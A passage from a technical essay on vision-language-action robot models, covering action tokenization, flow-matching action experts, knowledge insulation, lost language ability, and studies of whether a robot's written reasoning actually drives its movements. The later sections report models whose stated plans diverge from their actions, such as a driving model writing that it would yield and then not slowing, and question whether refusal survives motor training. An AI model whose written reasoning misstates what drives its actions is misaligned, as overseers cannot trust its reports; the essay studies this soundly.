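Three of the WidowX tasks are more informative about goals. The experimenters put two objects in the scene, asked for one, returned everything to the same starting position and asked for the other. OpenVLA scored 27 out of 30 on these tasks and RT-2-X scored 25.5. RT-1-X, a small model that did not start from a VLM, scored 9. For OpenVLA and RT-2-X, changing only the words usually changed which object the robot went for, as one would expect from general competence. But the test covered only three pairs of objects, and no instruction conflicted with a strong habit.

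Adapting OpenVLA to a new task also takes fairly little computing power. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, here 1.4% of the total. This took 10 to 15 hours on a single data-center processor and gave a success rate of 68.2% in 33 trials, compared with 69.7% for retraining all the weights. Training only the last layer gave 30.3%, and training everything except the image-processing part gave 47.0%. Learning a new task apparently required changes both to how the network processes images and to how it turns the result into movements.

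### Faster and finer outputs

Producing movements one token at a time is slow. A robot with two arms may need 14 numbers per movement, so a plan for the next 25 movements takes 14 × 25 = 350 tokens. *OAT* (2026) identifies this as the main practical weakness of binning. One remedy is to compress the movements before turning them into tokens. *ActionPiece* (2026) explains that a method called FAST describes a short stretch of movement as a sum of waves, rounds the strength of each wave, and gives frequent combinations of the rounded values their own tokens.

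Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, took a different route with OpenVLA-OFT. They changed OpenVLA in three ways:

- The network computes all the numbers at once instead of waiting for each token before it starts on the next.
- It outputs a *chunk* of several future movements, eight in their simulated tests, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the network runs again.
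- A small added network converts the language model's final internal state directly into continuous values, so there are no bins.

With continuous values, the loss can measure distance. For a chunk of *K* movements with *D* numbers each, where $a$ is the demonstrator's value and $\hat{a}$ the network's, it is the average absolute difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{KD}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left| \hat{a}_{t,d} - a_{t,d} \right|$$

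A near miss now costs less than a lurch in the wrong direction. The standard of correctness is still the demonstrator's movement.

On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the original OpenVLA succeeded 76.5% of the time after fine-tuning. Chunks and simultaneous output raised this to 90.2%, and continuous values then raised it to 95.3%. With a second camera on the wrist and information about the robot's own position, the model reached 97.1%. Without those extra inputs, it produced about 110 movements per second, 26 times as many as the original, which produced about 4.

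On a real robot with two arms and three cameras, Kim and colleagues found that the model could rely on visual cues and ignore the instruction. They added a component that feeds the instruction into the image processing. Without it, the robot approached the requested item only 33% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among three items. Good performance on LIBERO evidently did not guarantee that the same design would follow instructions on another robot.

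In their 2025 survey, Xu and colleagues described a general move from tokens to continuous outputs. Many current VLAs produce these outputs with larger added modules, often trained with flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise into a movement. According to *ActionCodec* (2026), however, tokens preserve more of the VLM's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions, and some leading models with continuous outputs also train on action tokens as a secondary task.

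A VLM can also perform well when it writes movements as ordinary integers, for instance from 0 to 1000. In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM this way without changing its vocabulary or structure. It succeeded on 94.7% of LIBERO trials without earlier training on large robot data sets. During training, Goyal and colleagues randomly hid characters in the target string, because the network can otherwise predict some digits by continuing the earlier numbers instead of using the image. Without this step, the success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points.

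*Actions as Language* (2025) has the model write phrases such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". Anybody can understand these phrases, unlike strings of numbers such as "1 128 124 136", but they describe only the movement and don't identify the object the robot is moving toward.

### What matching a demonstrator rewards

In the WidowX recordings used to train OpenVLA, every demonstration began with an action consisting entirely of zeros, meaning that the robot should not move. A network trained on these recordings learned to reproduce the zeros, which lowered its training loss, but in tests it often froze instead of completing tasks such as putting an eggplant into a pot. Deleting the first action from every demonstration mostly solved the problem.

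RT-2-X was trained on the uncleaned recordings and often froze in the same way. The OpenVLA team could not retrain it, so on the WidowX arm they always used its second most likely action. They considered this workaround worse than retraining, so part of OpenVLA's 20-point lead on that arm may reflect cleaner data.

The freezing is a modest example of a trained default. The arm is instructed to move, but it is in its starting position, where it tended to stay still in the demonstrations. Training copied this quirk of the recordings into the network, though no demonstrator intended to teach it, so it would be odd to say the network had a goal of standing still.

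A policy can copy demonstrated movements accurately and still fail at the task. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained two VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5, and two non-VLA imitation policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations. The task was to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it into a basket. Cowling then compared the policies' errors on 25 further demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. The policy that came closest to the demonstrators' movements, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position.

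The ranking exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Cowling measured the errors of different policies over different lengths of time, and predictions get worse further into the future. The two VLAs can be compared more fairly because their errors cover the same length of time. With 200 demonstrations, these errors were almost equal, at 4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Nearly all of the difference in success came from attempts in which SmolVLA never started moving. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

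The test demonstrations could not reveal this failure because every demonstrator eventually moved. For Diffusion Policy, the recordings again caused the failure, because they included the idle moments before the person first moved. Removing those moments from the training data raised its success from 2 out of 40 attempts to 34 out of 70.

A second reason for the gap is that a robot's mistakes affect what it sees next. The loss measures the error of each movement in a situation that a demonstrator reached. A robot that has drifted a few centimeters off course may be in a situation that doesn't appear in the demonstrations, and its next movement may be worse. Even without this effect, small error rates add up. If each step had a 1% chance of irrecoverably ruining the task, the robot would finish a 100-step task only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time.

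Copying error is still a useful measure, because a good demonstrator usually completes the task and a network that copies well enough usually does too. In *WorldToken* (2026), a comparison of 50 policies in simulated kitchens, policies with lower error generally succeeded more often, although success on individual tasks sometimes dropped as error fell. OpenVLA's steady progress over 27 passes through its data fits this pattern.

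The difference matters most when something goes wrong halfway through a task. Kim and colleagues tested RDT-1B, another VLA trained by imitation, on scooping food into a bowl. Sometimes the robot failed to move the bowl into place and then poured the food where the bowl should have been. They suspect that the model relied too much on the robot's joint positions and too little on its cameras. In the same experiments, π0, which was also trained by imitation, often tried again after a failed grasp. Imitation can therefore produce behavior that responds to the outcome, even though the loss doesn't measure whether the food ended up in the bowl.

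## Added action modules and what motor training does to the language model

Many later VLAs, including π0 and its successors, divide the work between two sets of weights. The VLM processes the camera images and the instruction. An *action expert*, a smaller added network, takes the VLM's internal states as input and generates the movements. The VLM no longer has to output movements, but training on demonstrations often changes it anyway, because developers commonly train the two parts together.

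### Why developers add an expert

The main reason to add an action expert is speed. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs from Physical Intelligence, the company that makes the π models. One of them, π0-FAST, outputs compressed action tokens one after another. It needs about 750 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card to produce one second of movement, so it can update its plan only about 1.3 times per second. π0, which has an expert, can do so 10 times per second. An expert also avoids the rounding that comes with tokens. In a test that involved opening a kitchen drawer, π0-FAST moved slowly and was often too imprecise to open it.

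A model can also avoid producing tokens one by one without an added expert. In *MMaDA-VLA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single network starts from blanks and fills in all the action tokens over several passes, along with a predicted picture of the resulting scene. The network succeeded on 98.0% of LIBERO trials.

### Flow matching

Most experts learn by flow matching, which starts from random noise. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the same equations for two current VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Each training step goes as follows:

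1. The program takes a chunk of a demonstrator's movement, $x_1$, and draws random noise of the same size, $x_0$.
2. It draws a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two: $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$.
3. The expert receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the VLM's internal states, *o*. It predicts a velocity, which should equal $x_1 - x_0$, the whole way from the noise to the demonstration.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

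$$L = \left\| v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2$$

For a single number in the chunk, suppose that the noise is −0.4, the demonstrator's value is 0.6 and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.15, and the target velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. If the expert predicts 0.8, the squared error is 0.04. (Driess and colleagues write the target the other way round, as noise minus demonstration, so their program has to subtract the prediction where this version adds it.)

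When the robot runs, there is no demonstration to mix in, so the program starts from noise alone. It gets a velocity from the expert, adds a fraction of that velocity to the current value, and repeats. With four steps and a velocity of 1.0 each time, each step adds 0.25, and the number goes from −0.4 to −0.15, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60. NVIDIA (2026) reports GR00T N1.7's speed with four such steps. The VLM processes each new camera image only once, and only the smaller expert runs at every step.

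A single large step would be faster but often give a bad movement. If half the demonstrators went around a cup on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), the best prediction from pure noise under squared error points to the average, 0, which leads straight into the cup. After a small step, the partly formed movement leans slightly to one side, depending on the starting noise, and the next prediction can favor that side. A model that predicts the movement directly, such as OpenVLA-OFT, cannot choose between two good routes this way.

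Flow matching is still imitation training, since the loss compares the expert's output only with a demonstrator's movement.

### Two ways to connect the parts

The VLM and the expert are both built from layers that use *attention*. For each input position, the network computes a query, compares it with keys computed for other positions, and brings in information from the positions that match best.

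In π0.5, the VLM consists of an image network with 400 million weights and a language model with 2.6 billion. The action expert has another 300 million, about 9% of the total. Wulff and Cangelosi describe the VLM and the expert as sharing one stack of layers. At each layer, the expert's queries can match the VLM's keys, so the expert can use the VLM's processing at that layer. The VLM cannot attend to the movements the expert is still generating.

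GR00T N1.7 separates the VLM from the action module more fully. Its 2-billion-weight VLM produces internal states, and a 32-layer action module takes them as input. The layers alternate between cross-attention, which brings in information from the VLM, and self-attention, which relates the parts of the planned movement to one another. By default, the words of the instruction are available only at every fourth layer. NVIDIA says the whole model has 3 billion weights, which leaves roughly a billion for the action module and its connections.

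In both models, the instruction reaches the expert only through the VLM's states. If those states don't distinguish the red cup from the blue one, the expert has no other source for the distinction.

### Blocking the expert's gradient

Training computes a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. The expert's prediction depends on the VLM's states, so the gradient flows back through the expert into the VLM unless the developer stops it. This is risky at the start of training, when a new expert's weights are random and its gradients carry little information about how the VLM should represent a task.

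Driess and colleagues found that this ordinary kind of training makes the model worse at following instructions. In one example, π0 was supposed to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. They suspect that the expert's gradients disturb what the VLM learned earlier.

The obvious remedy, freezing the VLM and training only the expert, failed badly in the paper's tests, with performance as low as 0%. The VLM's original training included no robot data, and its states apparently lacked the information that precise movement requires.

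Their own method, *knowledge insulation*, lets the expert read the VLM's states but treats those states as fixed numbers when computing the expert's gradient. With $h$ for the states and sg ("stop-gradient") for this treatment, the loss is in simplified form

$$L = L_{\text{tokens}}(\theta_{\text{VLM}}) + L_{\text{flow}}\big(\theta_{\text{expert}},\, \text{sg}[h(\theta_{\text{VLM}})]\big)$$

Only the first term can change the VLM. It includes the demonstrators' movements, encoded as compressed action tokens, as well as ordinary text about pictures and descriptions of what the robot should do next. Robot demonstrations therefore still retrain the whole VLM, much as in RT-2. When the robot runs, it needs only the action expert's movements, not the action tokens. Driess and colleagues consider the block sensible only because the VLM also learns to predict actions itself. During training, the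 action tokens and the expert's version of the same movement are hidden from each other, because either would reveal the other.

They retrained rival designs on their own data and removed parts of their method one at a time:

- Without the gradient block, the robot followed instructions less well on a task that involved putting named household items in a drawer in an unfamiliar room. On clearing a table, it followed them well even without the block, provided that training included web-style pictures and text.
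- Web-style data mattered most when the robot had to handle objects it had never seen.
- Simple bins in place of compressed tokens gave a worse robot, though still a better one than the expert's loss alone.
- π0, which learns only from the expert's loss, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table.

The gradient block and the web data therefore seem to protect the VLM in overlapping ways. The insulated model does not have a clear advantage on every benchmark. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, it scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO's long tasks, it reached 85.8%, below OpenVLA-OFT's 94.5%.

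Even with insulation, the robot sometimes ignored its instruction, which Driess and colleagues attribute to correlations in the training data. Blocking gradients can't remove these correlations, because the language model and the action module still learn from the same demonstrations.

### When freezing works

Freezing the VLM worked at NVIDIA, although it failed at Physical Intelligence. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) describes a model whose VLM stayed frozen through both pretraining and fine-tuning. In one test, a humanoid robot was told which of two fruits to put on a plate. The previous version, N1, followed the instruction 46.6% of the time, which is about chance, while N1.5 did so 93.3% of the time.

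The improvement can't all be attributed to freezing, because NVIDIA also changed the VLM, the training data, the connection between the parts and the loss. A comparison in simulation, with both architectures trained from scratch, excludes some of these differences. In that comparison, success on the Language Table benchmark rose from 52.8% to 93.2%.

NVIDIA's result may differ from Physical Intelligence's because NVIDIA had already tuned its VLM to locate objects and understand physical scenes, and because N1.5 had four trainable layers between the frozen VLM and the action module. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) reports that the next version dropped those layers and instead unfroze the top four layers of the VLM during pretraining. That VLM had already been trained to predict a robot's next action, so even the layers that stayed frozen had learned something about acting. NVIDIA still lists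 following instructions across many tasks among the difficulties of N1.6.

### Language ability after action training

Robot tests measure instruction following directly, but they don't show how much of the original VLM survives. For that, researchers give the VLA the same questions about pictures that they would give a VLM. *Actions as Language* reports the following scores, including those of its own model, VLM2VLA, which writes its movements in words:

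| Test | OpenVLA's VLM → OpenVLA | VLM2VLA's VLM → VLM2VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 35.0 → 26.3 | 46.0 → 42.7 | 24.0 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 42.5 → 0 | 68.9 → 64.9 | 10.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 17.5 → 0 | 80.6 → 78.4 | 4.6 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 30.8 → 0 | 50.6 → 43.3 | 2.7 |

OpenVLA's robot training included no web data, so its collapse isn't surprising. π0.5 was trained with web data and still did poorly. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the VLM it came from. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0.5 scored 8.2 and π0-FAST scored 9.9. On questions about spatial relations in robot scenes, PaliGemma scored 21.7 and π0.5 scored 0.

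These scores probably overstate how much motor training harms instruction following. OpenVLA scores zero on three of the tests in the table, yet in its developers' own trials, it usually went for the correct object when the instruction named one of two. When Aissi and colleagues asked π0.5 to describe a scene, it produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" but no coherent sentence. Motor training seems to damage the ability to answer in text more than the ability to connect words with objects. An instruction can still set such a robot's goal, but people can't find out what the robot has understood by asking it.

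### Smaller changes to the weights

VLM2VLA keeps most of its language ability because it learns through LoRA, the low-rank method that OpenVLA's developers used for new tasks. To each weight matrix *W*, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices and trains only those:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. VLM2VLA's developers expected LoRA to work only if the robot data resembled what the VLM already knew, so they turned the movements into words. To test this, they trained a second version in which ten rarely used tokens replaced the digits in the movements. It kept its language ability about equally well, scoring 64.2 on TextVQA and 74.6 on DocVQA, so LoRA apparently prevented most of the forgetting.

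The robot used its knowledge better with words than with rare tokens. In one task, it had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data. The version with words succeeded 60% of the time and the version with rare tokens 30%, in 30 trials each. A VLM can keep its knowledge through motor training and still fail to use it when controlling the robot.

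VLM2VLA loses speed and dexterity in exchange. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate actions in each cycle, the robot could not rotate its gripper, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to check whether each step was finished. OpenVLA did better on simple, familiar tasks.

### Restoring language ability afterward

Aissi and colleagues tried to repair finished VLAs without retraining either model. They subtracted the VLM's weights from the VLA's and split the difference in each layer into separate directions of change, ordered by size. For each direction *k*, a short optimization then chose a number $\alpha_k$ between 0 (undo the change) and 1 (keep it):

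$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of the change and $u_k v_k^{\top}$ is its pattern. The merged version of π0.5 scored 48.7 on VQAv2, close to the original VLM. Its average success on three LIBERO task sets was 90.2%, down from 91.3% before merging. Most of the forgetting was evidently unnecessary for the motor skill, at least on these simulated tasks. The data for choosing the $\alpha_k$ also came from LIBERO, so the result may not carry over to other robots. The method worked less well on π0-FAST, which recovered to only 28.9 on VQAv2 and dropped from 80% to about 71% on LIBERO.

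A cruder merge shows how widely motor training had altered the VLM. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the 16 largest directions of change in each layer, the robot's success rate was 0%. It reached 64% with 256 directions and exceeded 90% only with 1,024 or more. The action expert was left intact in every case, so the robot's skill was not contained in the expert alone, although some failure was to be expected because the expert had been trained to work with the altered VLM. Motor skill doesn't always require so many directions, since VLM2VLA learned to act with LoRA, which limits their number from the start.

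Restoring a VLA's language ability can also harm its movements. Developers sometimes train a VLA specialized for movement further on written reasoning and questions about pictures. In *DualVLA*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the resulting models often act worse than before, which they call action degeneration. In their main example, the success rate on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks, fell from 56.0% to 53.0%.

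DualVLA traces part of the problem to repetitive reasoning text, which made up so much of the training data that it crowded out the movements. The researchers removed this text except at moments when both the scene and the robot's motion changed markedly. They also used two existing models as teachers, training DualVLA to match the output probabilities of a movement specialist on robot data and those of a generalist on picture questions.

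DualVLA reached 61.0% on SimplerEnv and averaged 65.4 on eight language-and-picture tests, nearly matching the 65.5 of the generalist it started from. Without the generalist as a teacher, the robot did slightly better at its tasks, but the average on the language tests fell to 30.7. The two abilities therefore still compete somewhat, although careful training makes the conflict much smaller.

### Does the robot keep the model's restraint?

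Modular systems were reassuring partly because the planner keeps a language model's common sense and perhaps its habit of refusing harmful requests. The tests above give some evidence about common sense but don't measure refusal. A model could keep its scores on documents and photographs and still stop refusing harmful requests.

The way VLAs produce movements gives some reason to expect that they lose the VLM's ability to refuse requests. A chatbot refuses in words, but RT-2's program blocks ordinary words while the robot is working. An action expert generates a movement every time it runs, so it could refuse only by keeping the robot still, and the demonstrations it learns from show people doing what the instruction asked. Even if the VLM would still write a refusal when asked, nothing in this training teaches the expert to match its movements to that answer. *Actions as Language* illustrates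 its model reasoning about a safety risk, but its robot trials involved harmless requests such as picking up a carrot.

### Which weights the demonstrations change

The argument that goals move into the weights began with the claim that action training changes the weights that interpret the goal. How far this is true depends on the design. If the VLM stays frozen, motor training can't change how it represents an instruction, but the action module learns from the same demonstrations and can still develop a trained default. The table covers only training on robot actions, because some of the frozen VLMs had already been trained for physical tasks.

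| Design | What action data change in the VLM | What else they train |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Its weights, through action tokens, with web data mixed in | Nothing; there is no separate action module |
| OpenVLA | Its weights, through action tokens, without web data | Nothing |
| VLM2VLA | Only small low-rank additions | Nothing |
| π0 | Its weights, through the expert's gradient | The action expert |
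| π0.5, as Driess and colleagues describe it | Its weights, first through action tokens and then jointly with the expert | The action expert, added in the second stage |
| Knowledge insulation | Its weights, through action tokens but not through the expert | The action expert |
| GR00T N1.5 | Nothing | The action module and connecting layers |
| GR00T N1.6, pretraining | The top four layers | The action module and connecting layers |
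| GR00T N1.7, default fine-tuning | Nothing | The action module and connecting layers |

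## Plans written by the action model, and whether its movements follow them

Many VLAs now write text before they output a movement. RT-2 did this in a few examples, naming a chocolate bar before it reached for one. As with SayCan's plan, a person can read this *written reasoning* to see the next step before the arm moves. But the only instruction SayCan's motor policies received was the name of the chosen skill. A VLA that writes a plan still has the full instruction and the camera image when it generates the movement, so it may not need the plan.

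### How a movement can bypass the text

Let *o* stand for everything the model receives (camera images, joint positions and the instruction), *r* for its written reasoning and *a* for the movement. The model generates the text first and the movement second:

$$p(a, r \mid o) = p(r \mid o) \times p(a \mid r, o)$$

The second factor contains *o* as well as *r*. At one extreme, the network's actions don't depend on the text it has written, and $p(a \mid r, o) = p(a \mid o)$. At the other, they depend on the text alone. That wouldn't work for most tasks, because "pick up the mug" doesn't include the mug's position. Ideally the text determines which object the robot reaches for and the image determines where the hand goes.

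Training doesn't guarantee this division of labor. Developers usually add a loss for the text to the loss for the movement, with weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_a$:

$$L = -\lambda_r \log p(r \mid o) - \lambda_a \log p(a \mid r, o)$$

During training, *r* is an annotation that matches the recorded movement. Often another model wrote it from a video after the demonstration, so it never guided the demonstrator. If the annotation can also be predicted from the image and the instruction, the network can ignore it without increasing the training loss, just as it can ignore an instruction that always accompanies the same scene.

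Text and movement will usually match whether or not the movement depends on the text. Suppose the image and instruction clearly point to a mug, and two unconnected parts of a network, one for text and one for movement, each choose the mug 99% of the time and a bowl otherwise. They agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. The robot would nearly always do what it had written, even though neither output influences the other.

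### Three kinds of written plan

Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced *embodied chain-of-thought* in 2024, named after the step-by-step reasoning of language models. They trained a policy to reason in text about its task before each movement, partly so that people could inspect and correct the reasoning. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when Zawalski's team rewrote the text once per attempt based on human feedback. The text evidently influenced that policy's movements.

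π0.5 writes less. Its text names only the current subtask, for example "pick up the plate", and the action expert then generates the movement. The phrase is about as long as one of SayCan's skill names, but the model isn't limited to a fixed list, and the action expert can still use the image and the original instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA with a thinking mode that developers can switch on or off. When it is on, the model adds text to its own input before it moves. Each entry contains a "next step" and a "motion description". The next step covers a few seconds of work, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand. The motion description lists movements of individual body parts, such as "left arm moves forward" or a slight turn of the wrist.

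On tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by color, the robots made considerably more progress when thinking was turned on. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* attributes the gain to splitting the task into two easier problems: turning a long request into a short command, which draws on what the VLM already knows, and turning that command into a movement, which is simpler than doing everything at once. In one recording, a humanoid robot had just grasped a ball when its written plan changed to putting the ball in a bag. Later, a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left, and the next written step was to pick the bottle up with the left hand.

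The comparison shows that this model works better when it writes before moving, but not that different text would have changed the robot's movements. A model trained to write first might do worse without text merely because the input is unfamiliar. To find out whether the movements depend on the content of the text, researchers have to change that content.

### Better driving without better reasoning

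In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which is written reasoning that improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. Their evidence comes from Alpamayo, a family of self-driving VLAs that write a short justification and then output a path.

The researchers compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes, one trained by imitation and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' justifications differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to a human driver's, both along the road and from side to side.

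Steering improved most reliably in scenes where the annotator preferred the reasoning of the version trained with reinforcement learning. But it also improved in scenes where neither version's reasoning fit, and in some where the older version's reasoning was better. Where the two versions gave similar reasoning, position along the road improved about equally whether or not that reasoning fit the scene. Reinforcement learning had often improved the path without improving the reasoning. This is weak evidence about what caused the path, because nobody altered the reasoning to test its effect, and splitting 200 scenes into so many categories leaves few in each.

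Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by an intervention. They divide the reasoning into a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a driving decision $z_3$, such as "keep lane". Suppose that someone overwrites the decision with a different one, $z_3'$. In a faithful model,

$$p(a \mid \text{do}(z_3 = z_3'), z_1, z_2, o) = p(a \mid z_3')$$

The "do" means that someone sets the text from outside, and the path depends only on the new decision. If someone changes an earlier step, the model would continue from the new text and act only on the decision it reaches. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right, even if everything in the camera image favors staying in the lane.

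Taken literally, this definition is too strict for almost any robot, because the observation *o* doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A car with a plan to turn right still needs the image to find the curb. A more practical standard would let the text determine the goal of the movement and the image determine its details.

Since this definition is hard to train on directly, the researchers built a critic, a VLM that judges whether pairs of items are consistent. It checks the scene description against the image, the justification against the description, the decision against the justification, and the path against both the decision and the justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the critic's training data, and on a sample of 100 traces it agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

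Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model with a reward for satisfying the critic as well as for an accurate path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, unseen in training, its outputs were consistent 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded for an accurate path alone and 57.5% for one rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning. The reported gains of 18% and 4% are these differences in percentage points. The model's paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the model trained with the path reward alone. Gemini also graded this comparison, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

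In a test that added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes, the new model described the hazard and responded to it correctly in five scenes (7.6%), while Alpamayo 1.5 did so in three (4.6%). These counts are far too small to establish an advantage. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass all five consistency checks if the judge makes no mistakes, but an unfaithful model can also pass them all. As in the example of the mug, an image may separately lead a driving model to write "stop for the red light" and to stop the car. Consistency training can produce this result, since a model can satisfy the critic by writing a better justification for a path it would have taken anyway.

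### Experiments that change the text

Researchers have now tried the missing intervention on several models, with very different results. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo 1.5 with DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes a few sentences before each batch of ten movements.

In one driving scene, Alpamayo was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its written plan was to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text that identified the arrow and included a plan to stop, the planned path slowed toward the stop line. The error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters. The researchers also corrected the text automatically during simulated drives, without changing Alpamayo's weights. In the 300 scenes where the original model strayed furthest from the human driver's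 path, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 scenes, the change in collisions was not statistically significant.

DeepThinkVLA responded very differently. About 81% of its texts called for grasping or releasing something, but the gripper then moved as stated only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise moved no more than two millimeters. Some of these small movements may be harmless, since the text can include "grasp the pot" while the arm is still on the way, and ten movements may not be enough to get there. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the text called for releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

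Karnik and colleagues then replaced DeepThinkVLA's text in 100 simulated attempts. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish, and 91% with no text at all. Reversing the intended action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The edits did change many gripper commands, so the text had some effect on the network's output, but the changes had no clear relation to what the text meant.

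Trinh and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same model. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that all take place in one simulated scene, so the robot can't infer its task from the objects it sees. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the written reasoning, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

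| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Text the model wrote when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows use the same wrong instruction and differ only in the text, but their success rates differ by 47.8 points. If the text had only repeated what the image showed, swapping it would have made no difference. The test doesn't separate the effect of adding the right text from that of removing the wrong one, which would have required a run with the wrong instruction and an empty text. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. The shortfall was 38 points,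 so the instruction seems to influence the movement directly as well.

The two experiments are probably compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the robot had another way to identify its goal. Trinh and colleagues also tried wrong object names in the reasoning on other LIBERO tasks, where the goal is easier to infer from the scene. This lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points, compared with about 20 on LIBERO-Goal. DeepThinkVLA appears to use its text mostly to identify the relevant object when the image doesn't make this clear, and very little to decide what the gripper should do next.

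In other models, the text has more influence on the movements. Trinh and colleagues cite another team's test of GraspVLA, which paired the model's reasoning with instructions for different tasks. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. Editing the reasoning could therefore redirect this robot, but a new instruction could do so only if the reasoning changed too.

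The influence of text can also depend on the kind of output. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues gave a driving model from the carmaker Li Auto a fixed piece of wrong reasoning. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 72.14% to 11.84% on choosing a direction. Reversing only the direction words in the model's own text had nearly the same effect. But when the model had to draw a path toward a target, wrong reasoning raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 meters. The reasoning for the first task presumably contained the answer in words, so the model could copy it, whereas a path consists of coordinates that the text doesn't contain.

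### Making the movement follow the plan

Training can strengthen the link between text and movement. In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on demonstrations with either embodied chain-of-thought or subtask text. In both cases, the action expert attended mostly to the image and very little to the text. Attention doesn't prove what caused a movement, but this pattern is what one would expect if the network didn't need the text.

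They then wrote a different kind of text, which connects the present situation to the next action and its intended effect. The action expert attended to this text more. Even so, when they gave the model text that contradicted the scene, its predicted movements changed little. They therefore replaced about 5% of the training texts with ones that contradicted the demonstrator's movement and penalized the network for staying close to that movement:

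$$L_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, m - d)^2\right]$$

Here *d* is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements, and *m* is the required minimum difference. With invented values of 0.5 for *m* and 0.2 for *d*, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If *d* is 0.5 or more, the penalty is zero. This trains the network to change its movement when the text is contradictory, but doesn't specify which movement would be right.

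With the full method, π0.5's success rate on 120 simulated tasks rose from 28.1% to 45.0% when the instructions were specific and from 15.2% to 45.1% when they were vague. The text apparently supplied what the vague instructions left out. A separate, much larger VLM wrote the text while the robot was running, because Puthumanaillam and colleagues found the built-in language model less reliable at writing such text than at using it. The readable plan is therefore no longer the VLA's own, and part of the improvement comes from the second model's knowledge.

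Another approach checks each movement before the robot makes it, without changing the model's weights. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a gap in faithfulness as a mismatch between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. Foutter and colleagues' definition instead concerns what happens inside the network.

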